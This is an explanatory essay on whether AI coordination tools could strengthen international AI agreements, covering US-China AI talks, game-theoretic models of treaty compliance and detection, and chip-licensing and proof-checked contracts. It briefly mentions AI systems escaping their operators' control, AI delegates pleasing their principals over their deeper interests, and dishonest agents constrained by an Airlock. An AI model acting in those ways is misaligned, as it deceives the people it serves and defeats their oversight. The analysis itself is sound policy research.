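# Whether AI coordination tools can improve international agreements on AI

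## What are AI coordination tools, and what is a good international agreement?

An AI coordination tool is an AI system that parties use to monitor, analyse, negotiate, arbitrate or enforce an agreement between them. The parties can be neighbours, companies or states. Some researchers and AI developers expect these tools to help states with agreements about AI, such as a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model (its training compute), or a duty to warn other governments when an AI system escapes its operators' control.

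A government or company that slows down to test its AI systems may fall behind a rival that does not, so each hurries, even when all of them would prefer a slower pace. An agreement would let them all slow down if they can find terms that suit everyone and trust one another to keep them. Supporters of coordination tools think AI could help with both.

The claim appears in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, and in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could handle the arrival of very capable AI. Its essay treats rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-run prospects, and argues that some uses of AI can lower that risk. These uses include coordination tools, tools for forecasting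 and reasoning, and tools for specific hazards such as engineered pathogens. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) gives designs for six coordination tools.

According to Forethought, negotiators often miss the best deal available because time is short, there are many parties, or nobody can speak openly about what they want. An AI system could work through far more proposals than a diplomat can, and could process private information without passing it on. The case for AI in verification applies only to deals that every decision-maker would welcome if they could trust the others to comply. These deals lie within the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Better tools may help the parties reach a deal in this range when mistrust or slow haggling is stopping them. Verification can also widen the range, because a wary government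 values a deal more when it can check the other side's compliance. But if a government would rather race than accept any limit its rival could accept, the range is empty and a faster search won't find a deal.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that markets will eventually produce many of these tools, but argue that when AI improves quickly, a lead of a few months can decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. They add that anyone can speed up a helpful tool alone, whereas delaying a harmful one may need consensus. They suggest that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus now on AI applications of this sort, including coordination tools. That is a large share of people to commit to an untried idea. Neither Forethought piece tests a tool on a treaty, and Forethought says it is not yet confident which parts of the field are best and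 has seen no convincing analysis from others.

### What the tools would do

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. For example, an AI system might compare satellite images with electricity records to spot a large data centre that a state has not declared. Verification means judging from such information whether the party is complying, for example whether the data centre's chips carried out a training run above an agreed limit. Human inspectors do both jobs in other fields. AI could help them check more because it reads quickly. It might also ease the transparency-security trade-off, the problem that access which proves compliance can also expose military or commercial secrets. Forethought proposes a confidential inspector, an AI system that examines secret data and reports only whether a party kept the rule.

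Analysis comes earlier, when governments are working out what a set of terms would mean for them. A small foreign ministry could ask a system to compare forty drafts of one clause and estimate which would constrain its country's laboratories. Forethought imagines tools that explore many possible agreements and examine how different coalitions would receive each one. Forecasting systems with strong track records could also help. Two governments that expect different things from AI will want different treaties, and a forecast they both trust might bring their expectations closer together.

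For negotiation, Forethought sketches a system in which each party has an AI delegate that reads background documents, asks the party about its priorities and builds a model of what the party wants. A neutral AI mediator then talks to all the delegates, receives confidential information, searches for deals that every side would like and sends proposals back for the humans to decide on. In a negotiation over compute, one government might tell the mediator privately that it could accept a lower limit if it took effect a year later, and the mediator could look for a deal along those lines without revealing the concession. Forethought acknowledges that, by known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, unless the designers give up many good deals. A simpler related tool, fast facilitation, interviews a group of 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree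 and disagree, and redrafts a joint statement until it has broad support.

Arbitration settles disputes about an agreement already in force. For example, two states might disagree over whether computing power that one of them rents abroad counts towards its limit. In Forethought's design, the arbitration system records how it interprets the key terms before any dispute, and both parties confirm that interpretation. When a dispute arises, the system gathers documents, interviews each side, simulates a debate between reasonable positions where the evidence conflicts, and issues a ruling with its reasons. The losing party can pay for a deeper automated review, then for human auditors, and can finally go to court.

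Enforcement is the consequence that follows a violation. In a simple example, each party places a deposit with a third party in advance, and the system pays it to the injured side after a ruling. This part of the design is poorly suited to states. Forethought acknowledges that automated rulings are useful only if the legal system recognises them or the contract executes itself. No court can make the United States or China pay the way it can make a company pay, by seizing its assets, and it would be hard to agree on a deposit large enough to deter either country from breaking a limit on AI.

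Forethought considers the tools less ready for higher-stakes uses. It thinks fast facilitation is fairly feasible with present systems. It says automated negotiation cannot yet be made secure enough for high-stakes use, and that nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve its principal's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the moment. The full version of arbitration would need to be fairer and more neutral than developers can now make it. So the versions closest to use suit an office or an online marketplace, and a treaty between rival powers would come last. The remaining sketches are less relevant to treaties. One introduces people who would gain from knowing each other, and another lets citizens scrutinise their own institutions without exposing sensitive information. Forethought also warns that confidential coordination would help price-fixers and coup plotters as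 well as diplomats.

### Content, compliance and effectiveness

Such tools might improve an agreement's content, compliance with it, or its effectiveness. Content is what the parties promise, including how far that differs from what they would have done anyway. Compliance is whether they do what they promised. Effectiveness is whether the agreement changes the outcome it was meant to change, compared with having no agreement. An agreement can do well on one of these and badly on another.

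Suppose a treaty limits training compute. For each state, let *b* be the compute its largest training run would use without the treaty, *p* the ceiling it promises to respect, and *a* the compute its largest run uses once the treaty is in force. The promise requires the state to use less compute only if *p* is lower than *b*. The state complies if *a* is no higher than *p*. The treaty's effect on that state is *b* − *a*.

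States can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect. Suppose two states, Arvia and Belmar, would each train their largest model next year with 4 × 10²⁶ operations without a treaty. They sign one with a ceiling of 10 × 10²⁶. Inspectors visit every data centre, AI systems check every log, and nobody finds a breach, but both states train exactly the models they would have trained anyway.

Suppose Arvia and Belmar had instead agreed on a ceiling of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that Arvia kept to it while Belmar cheated and used 3 × 10²⁶. Half of the parties would be in breach, but the combined compute of their two largest runs would still fall from 8 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a cut of more than a third. Ranking the two treaties by compliance would therefore put the first treaty, which is useless, above this one.

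Although the example stipulates *b*, nobody observes it for a real treaty, and it may depend on what each side fears from the other. If Arvia and Belmar, without a treaty, would each have suspected the other of preparing a giant model and raced up to 12 × 10²⁶, then the loose ceiling of 10 × 10²⁶ did hold them back. A generous limit can therefore still matter by reassuring each side about the other, and a record of good compliance alone cannot show whether a treaty changed what the parties did.

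The example also shows two ways a tool could help. Better monitoring of the strict treaty might improve compliance by catching Belmar and bringing its training run down to the ceiling. It would achieve nothing under the loose treaty, because there is no breach to catch. The same technology might do more before anyone signs. Arvia may have refused the lower ceiling only because it could not tell whether Belmar would respect it. If so, a credible way to check would change the treaty's content. Forethought's argument about trust depends mostly on this second route. An effective agreement may still be bad for outsiders, since two governments can cooperate at a third country's expense.

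### Why the tools count as state capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to gather information, raise revenue and carry out its decisions. Census offices, tax services, reconnaissance satellites and trained inspectors all add to it, and so do AI coordination tools. Monitoring systems help a government find out more. Analysis and drafting tools let a small staff do work that used to require a large one. Systems that track what domestic laboratories are doing help a government keep promises it has made to other countries.

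The claim about AI can therefore be partly tested before the tools are finished. States have grown far more capable over the past few centuries, and unevenly, so history offers a record of what happened to their behavior toward one another and toward shared problems. If added capacity by itself tends to produce better agreements, that record should show signs of it. But a government can use capacity for whatever it wants, so a ministry with excellent analysts may write a stricter treaty or find a cleverer loophole.

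The comparison fits some tools better than others. A satellite serves the government that owns it, while the neutral mediator and confidential inspector in Forethought's designs would serve both sides and would be valuable because neither side controlled them. Past growth in national capacity is a fair test for the analyst's assistant but a weaker one for these shared tools. Earlier treaties with common monitoring arrangements are a closer precedent for them.

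### The agreements that exist now

The broadest treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can join the convention; the United States signed it on the opening day. Parties commit to keeping activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Monitoring relies on the parties' own periodic reports to a conference of the parties about the steps they have taken. The convention gives no international body the power to inspect laboratories or data centres, and it does not cover national defence.

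In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 expert members assess research on the technology's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI. They may well leave governments better informed, but neither asks states to commit to any limits, so there is no compliance to verify.

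Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the article, Chinese commentators saw these partnerships as one reason for Washington's interest in talks. Talks between the two countries matter most for any limit on advanced AI, because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers.

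Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that China and the US would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both sides were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations (秦, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

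Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then held a summit in Washington. It ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. The White House then published a fact sheet late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the fact sheet announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents.

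The official American and Chinese texts use different names for the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both leaders agreed to adopt it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported the term as agreed by both sides. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, announces a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Otherwise the two texts describe much the same outcome. Agreeing on definitions for a treaty will take work if the governments cannot settle on a name for the technology in parallel announcements.

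A larger gap is that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or what each side must tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a channel might still be worth having: if AI agents got into one country's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A channel would let that government offer an explanation, but the first government could not use it to check whether the explanation was true.

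In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set a modest expectation for the next session, that the two sides would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments scheduled the session for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary from 24 November, still described the meeting as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or what resulted from it.

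Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had reached a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese side's account was more general. China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat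 algoritmus*.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or a person would have to confirm each strike. The answer determines how much the promise requires. Xi and the previous US president, Joe Biden, had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding therefore adds something only where it applies beyond nuclear weapons and requires more human involvement than the two armed forces already intended to keep.

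## When does better detection make states keep an agreement?

A government that can check its rival's conduct will find it easier to trust a promise such as the one about human control of military AI. But the rival will keep the promise only if it expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from cheating. That depends on three things that better monitoring doesn't change by itself: what the agreement is worth to the rival, how tempting a violation is, and what other states do when they find out.

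### Why states miss deals that would benefit both

Much of the theory comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions two rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, illustrates this with two invented countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war. If the disputed land is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, Strongland expects 70 from a war and Weakville expects 10. Both therefore prefer peace under any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90, which is called the bargaining range.

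*Rationalist explanations for war* gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders can miss such a deal. One is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If Strongland thinks it has a 95% chance of winning and Weakville thinks that chance is 60%, Strongland will demand at least 85 and Weakville will offer at most 70.

AI makes this problem worse. Delaney notes that satellites can show roughly how much data-centre capacity a country has, but that it is far harder to tell from outside what algorithms run there or how capable the models are. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems, and also stresses how difficult AI capabilities are to measure. Coordination tools, such as a confidential inspector or a forecast that both governments trust, might bring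 the estimates of 95% and 60% close enough for a deal. They might also backfire, because a government that learns how far ahead its rival is may feel more threatened.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit. Two countries of similar strength might agree today to share the benefits of AI, but if one later becomes much stronger, nothing forces it to keep the terms. Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, it would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over every other state. Other countries could then not punish it for breaking its promises. One commenter on the essay puts the chance of such an advantage below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent. Monitoring cannot show what a state will do once nobody can punish it. It is more useful for an agreement not to build superintelligence,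 because it can reveal construction while other states can still respond.

When no deal would leave both sides better off, a tool can reveal this sooner, which may save some wasted diplomacy, but it cannot make the states want a deal. Even states that want to cooperate can limit their arms only so far. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models this limit as a "war constraint": each of two states must still make an attack unattractive to the other. An AI negotiator might find the deepest cut that satisfies this constraint, but it could not make a deeper cut safe.

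### A game of compliance and cheating

Detection matters most when a deal exists but each side might cheat on it, and a simple repeated game shows how much detection is enough. A state has signed a limit on training compute, and each year it either complies or cheats. Its payoff is *c* in a year when it complies and *c* + *g* in a year when it cheats undetected, so *g* is the gain from cheating. If it cheats, inspectors detect it that year with probability *p*. Detection ends the agreement and both sides start racing again, which gives the state a lower payoff *d* in every later year. The state discounts the future by a factor δ, so with δ = 0.9 it values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff now.

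If the state cheats this year, it gains *g* at once. With probability *p* it then loses *c* − *d* every year from next year on. The present value of that loss is δ(*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ), so compliance is worthwhile if

*p* × δ(*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*

or, rearranged,

*p* ≥ *g*(1 − δ)/(δ(*c* − *d*)).

The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until inspectors catch it, because it faces the same choice each year. The table shows the formula's results for δ = 0.9. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI agreement.

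| Gain from cheating (*g*) | Yearly loss after detection (*c* − *d*) | Detection probability needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.67 (impossible) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.11 (impossible) |
| 30 | 5 | 0.67 |

In the top row, catching a little more than a quarter of violations each year is enough to make the state comply. In the second row, the gain from a violation is 30, and no amount of monitoring is enough. Losing 2 a year forever is equivalent to losing only 18 today, so the state would violate the agreement even if it knew that inspectors would catch it. In the third row, the gain is back to 5, but the agreement is worth so little to the state that its collapse hardly matters. The bottom row combines the gain of 30 with a heavier consequence for violations, which makes monitoring useful again.

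Whether a state keeps an agreement also depends on its patience. If detection is certain, the condition becomes δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c* − *d*), which is about 0.71 in the top row and 0.94 in the second. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that a similar threshold exists for two AI agents who deal with each other repeatedly under a contract, assuming every violation is detected. A government that thinks mainly about the next election may fall below the threshold when a more patient one would not. But patience can also delay an agreement. Fearon's 1998 article *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models states that first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. When they expect to live with the terms for a long time, enforcement is easier, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms.

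In the formula, *p* is the chance that the whole system of checks detects a violation. A violator will look for the weakest check, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the overall chance of detection at roughly that check's chance. Suppose inspectors would notice missing chips 95% of the time, a forbidden training run at a declared site 60% of the time, and a secret site 20% of the time. An AI system that raised the 60% to 99% would leave *p* near 20%, because a determined violator would build the secret site. That is below the 28% that even the easiest case in the table requires.

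### False alarms

Monitoring systems also accuse the innocent. Let *q* be the probability that a state which complies all year nevertheless sets off an alarm, and suppose that any alarm ends the agreement. Compared with immediate collapse, compliance is then worth (*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)), because the state enjoys the extra *c* − *d* only until the first false alarm. Cheating until detection is worth (*c* + *g* − *d*)/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)) on the same scale. The state complies if

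(*c* − *d*)(1 − δ(1 − *p*)) ≥ (*c* + *g* − *d*)(1 − δ(1 − *q*)).

A state that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply, so the false-alarm rate, *q*, has to stay low. With the values in the top row of the table and *p* = 0.5, it has to stay below about 6%. Even if inspectors caught every violation, it could be no higher than about 21%.

Making an AI detection system more sensitive usually catches more violations but also flags more innocent activity. Suppose a state complies when *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 5%. If the operators lower the threshold so that *p* rises to 0.7 and *q* to 15%, the system catches more cheats, but the condition fails and the state prefers to cheat.

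Real governments would investigate an alarm before abandoning a treaty, which lowers the effective *q* but gives a real violator more time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings and enforcement among the broader challenges for verification, but suggests they may be manageable.

### When AI raises the prize as well

AI progress may raise *p*, since better systems can read more satellite images and data-centre logs. It may also raise *g*, because a secret lead in AI becomes more valuable as the technology becomes more powerful. In the top row of the table, catching 30% of violations is just enough to deter cheating. If new tools double the detection rate from 30% to 60% while the gain from cheating grows from 5 to 12, the required rate rises to 67% and the agreement fails.

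*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause work on their most capable AI systems while one is six months ahead. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. The trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own program within that time, so the inspections needed to deter a violation become more intensive and more expensive as the pause goes on.

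In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause before it pays for inspections, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered. A country that cheats successfully therefore gains 0.7 over the pause. If the other side finds out in time, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3.2, a difference of 2.2. Dividing 0.7 by 2.2 gives the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating, about 32%. At this threshold, a secret attempt would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that could not survive the other side's success would want far more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

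In Gan's example, the agreement ends because monitoring becomes too expensive. By month 24, inspections good enough to deter cheating would reduce the value of the pause to 0.7, less than the 1 that each country gets from racing. Both countries would still benefit from the agreement until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8, and doubling it means the countries never agree. Cheaper verification, which AI tools might provide, would therefore matter a good deal. But the limit would fall from month 18.9 to 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six, or to 14.8 if a country needed one month to restart after a discovery.

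Deterrence is harder still in a closer race. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true, and it counts the money spent on inspections but not the transparency-security trade-off. Both simplifications make agreement look easier than it would be.

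### Does each side actually want to cheat?

All of this assumes that a state would gain by cheating if it could get away with it. Gan assumes the same, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side most prefers that nobody races and would race only if it expected the other to do so.

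They reach this conclusion by starting from the same assumptions as the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and racing would leave less time to prevent that. Whoever controlled the system could also overpower the winning country's own institutions. A government that took these dangers seriously would not want to build the system even if its rival wasn't building one.

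In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the game, mutual restraint gives each side 10 and a mutual race gives each side 1. On the reading that fits their text, racing alone gives 2 and holding back alone gives 0. If a government believes with probability *x* that its rival is holding back, its expected payoff is 10*x* from restraint and 2*x* + (1 − *x*) from racing. Restraint is better once *x* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. If racing alone gave 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *x*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

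In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring has to deter violations, so it must catch enough of them and a penalty must follow. In a trust dilemma, *g* is negative, so neither side needs deterring. Monitoring has to reassure each side that the other is complying, which it can do even if it misses many violations. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, it would hold back even without sanctions. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect little need for enforcement, and regard political will as a bigger obstacle than verification technology.

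Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous they think a race is, and Gan's payoff formula can show where one becomes the other. In the example, a country that advances alone creates a 20% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything it values. If that risk were above 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, a secret advance would leave the country worse off than the mutual pause, making the game a trust dilemma. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about each other's data centres and still disagree about whether they need strong enforcement, because one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 40%.

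Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find that an agreement could hold at lower levels of fear. They consider states that value winning the race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power and would have up to a 75% chance of winning if they broke the agreement first. A perceived 10% chance of catastrophe in a race could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. Without that risk, breaking it would be worth roughly 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, only slightly more than the 1 a state gets by staying, so a small risk of catastrophe removes the advantage. The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If a government valued winning at three times the present balance of power, the same calculation would require a catastrophe risk of more than 55%.

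Other experts doubt that the prize is so large. Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. For example, a country facing much better missile defences could still smuggle weapons into its enemy's cities. If he is right, cheating brings less military gain than either side fears, and the argument for a trust dilemma loses its main premise. The situation might then resemble the third row of the table, with a moderate temptation to cheat on an agreement that neither side values very much. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct. Analysis tools that gave both governments credible evidence about the dangers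 could therefore do more for an agreement than another monitoring system.

Katzke and Futerman's case is strongest for a narrow agreement against building superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will spread throughout the economy. Exceeding an ordinary limit on training compute would bring commercial and military advantages, with no obvious catastrophe just above the limit, so a negotiator would be wise to assume that the other side is tempted to exceed it.

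### Making consequences automatic

When states are tempted to break an agreement, heavier penalties can keep them in it even if better detection would not, as the bottom row of the table shows. In a meta-analysis of treaties, Hoffman and colleagues also found that enforcement mechanisms were the design feature most likely to make treaties more effective. But penalties can also harm the states that impose them. A government that discovers a violation may decide that sanctions would hurt its own companies, or that restarting a race is too dangerous. If a potential violator expects this, the threat does not deter it. Automating penalties could help, because states would decide to impose them before a violation occurred.

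The simplest penalty is to suspend benefits. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage proposes making access to new chips, chip-design tools and large-scale cloud computing conditional on compliance with agreed safety and security standards. A confirmed violation could end exports or lead to remote deactivation of hardware already delivered. He recommends graded responses, each with a specified trigger, and rewards for compliance, such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI. An AI system could track the triggers and start each step without waiting for a diplomatic meeting. Governments would still have to control the benefit, agree on the triggers and accept the lost trade. The penalty would also be uneven, because the United States could cut off chips that China wants to buy, but China would need some other benefit to withhold if the United States were the violator.

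Chip licences would build the consequence of a violation into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with an added security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Such a chip could require a short-term operating licence signed by a government, and it would stop working unless the government renewed the licence. If renewal depended on inspection, the computers would shut down by default after a violation, without anyone having to order a punishment. Licences would also help when a state claims to have lost some chips, because the authority could refuse to license those chips.

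However, a licence from a state's own government will not restrain that government. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider having the chips enforce a shared set of rules that could change only if all, or a large share, of the participating states signed the update. To withdraw, a state would have to make new chips without the restriction, which would give the others time to react.

Locking the rules into hardware seems to solve the commitment problem. But if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and it could build a lead while they worked out how to unlock them. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that an agreement based on verification alone, which everyone can abandon at once, would probably be more stable. Locking the rules into hardware would be better only if a very short violation could bring a decisive advantage, which they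 consider not particularly plausible at present.

Before anyone could trust such chips, governments would also have to agree on a design, station representatives in the factories and keep track of older chips without the security processor. Intelligence agencies would have to look for secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them.

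AI arbitration addresses a different part of the problem, false alarms. In the game above, any alarm ends the agreement. An arbitrator that both sides accept could examine the alarm first and trigger a penalty only if the evidence supports it, which would lower *q*. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one way to make such a ruling hard to manipulate. When they sign, the parties choose an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdicts on matters of judgement as true. Asking the same question again on the same evidence returns the recorded answer, so nobody can keep asking until they get a better ruling.

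States would find binding arbitration by an AI model harder to accept than companies would. They would have to commit to a verdict on matters of national security before knowing what it was, and they would have to hand over the evidence. A government that expected to lose could withhold records, and the arbitrator could not force it to release them. Each side could also study the chosen model for years and learn what kind of evidence misleads it.

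Ciliberto and colleagues propose contracts that go further and block forbidden actions. The parties write their terms in a formal language that a computer can check. Before an AI agent takes an action covered by the contract, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the terms. A program called the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, and the Airlock holds €300 in escrow until the work is complete. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, may book only hotels that an expert rates at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. When the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

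A treaty could use the same arrangement for deposits or for access to shared computing. A state's AI agent might have to prove that a planned training run stays under the ceiling before a jointly controlled data centre would start it. The guarantee holds even if the agent is dishonest, because the Airlock checks each action. But it covers only actions that have to pass through the Airlock, so it would not stop a training run at a secret data centre. The proof also depends on an accurate description of the outside world, so someone still has to confirm that the chips at the joint site are the ones in the records. Governments would have to give up custody of something valuable, agree on exact definitions and choose a host. So far the researchers have worked out the design for one agent under one contract.

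No automatic penalty stops a government from changing its mind about an agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Delaney suggests two more ambitious ways to make promises last. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to honour a treaty when they sign it, though their successors might intend something else. Alternatively, developers could build a superintelligent system that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would trust that refusal only if they could examine the system and make sure that nobody retrained it later, so the government with the world's most powerful AI would have to let its competitors inspect that AI.

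## Have more capable states treated one another better?

Since about 1800, states have learned to tax, count and police their populations in ways that earlier rulers could not. Life inside many of them became far safer. But researchers still disagree about whether war between states became rarer, which matters here because an AI treaty would depend on relations between states.

### How researchers measure capacity

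Nobody can observe state capacity directly, because governments do not always use all of their capacity. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, describe the evidence researchers use instead: how much money a state raises, how much it knows about its population, and how far its officials reach across its territory.

Tax revenue is a common measure of state capacity, partly because old budgets are easier to find than other records. It now equals about half of GDP in France and Denmark, according to Our World in Data's *State Capacity*. Until 1910, the early-industrialised countries collected less than 10% of national income in tax, according to Our World in Data's history of taxation. Knowable Magazine puts the average for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at about 9% of GDP in 1900 and 20% in 1950. The share depends on political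 choices as well as ability, since Denmark could tax less if its voters wanted to. Most governments in earlier centuries could not have taxed much more, so a low share is better evidence of weakness for them than for modern states.

Researchers rely more on judgement to measure the quality of a bureaucracy. The Varieties of Democracy project asks experts on each country how rigorous and impartial its officials are. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman combine such ratings with other data into a single index of 21 indicators. A large majority of countries have improved on it in recent decades, including Uganda and Vietnam, which started low, and Germany, which started high. Some countries have declined, especially those in conflict.

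"Information capacity" is the measure closest to what AI coordination tools would add. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) measures it by when 85 states since 1789 adopted five practices: a regular census, a civil register of births and deaths, a population register, a statistical agency and a statistical yearbook. The paper combines the five using a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Few countries collected these basic statistics before the nineteenth century, and many still lack some of the five.

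Brambor and colleagues recorded states' inputs because many other measures of capacity count results, such as low violent crime or high vaccination rates. Using those measures to show that capable states have less crime would be circular. Brambor and colleagues define capacity as the strength of the link between a policy and its intended outcome, whatever the policy is for.

### Capacity for war

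Broadstreet's *State capacity* quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly: "War made the state, and the state made war." Tilly argued that European rulers needed money for their armies, and that collecting it took assessors, treasuries and some bargaining with taxpayers. The new offices outlasted the war and allowed rulers to pay for a larger one. Rulers who fell behind lost territory to stronger rivals.

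Taxation fits this account fairly well. Britain introduced an income tax to help pay for the Napoleonic Wars and made it permanent in 1842. Across a sample of countries, income tax grew from about 5% of revenue in 1900 to about half by the end of the century. Its share jumped during both world wars and did not fully fall back afterwards. Countries with more warfare in their past also tend to have more capable states, according to an index described in Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022). War is not the whole explanation. Mares and Queralt (2013) argue in *The Origin of the Modern Fiscal State* that earlier work neglected the domestic politics behind Europe's income taxes. But if Tilly is even partly right, warlike states will tend to be capable even if capacity never caused a war.

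Governments used this new capacity to fight the two world wars. To conscript millions of men, they had to know who the men were, how old they were and where they lived. They then had to feed and arm them for years, which took rationing, war bonds and control over factories. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives middle estimates of about 15 million deaths in the First World War and 73 million in the Second. Governments could not have kept such large armies in the field for so long without censuses and tax offices, though these did not start either war.

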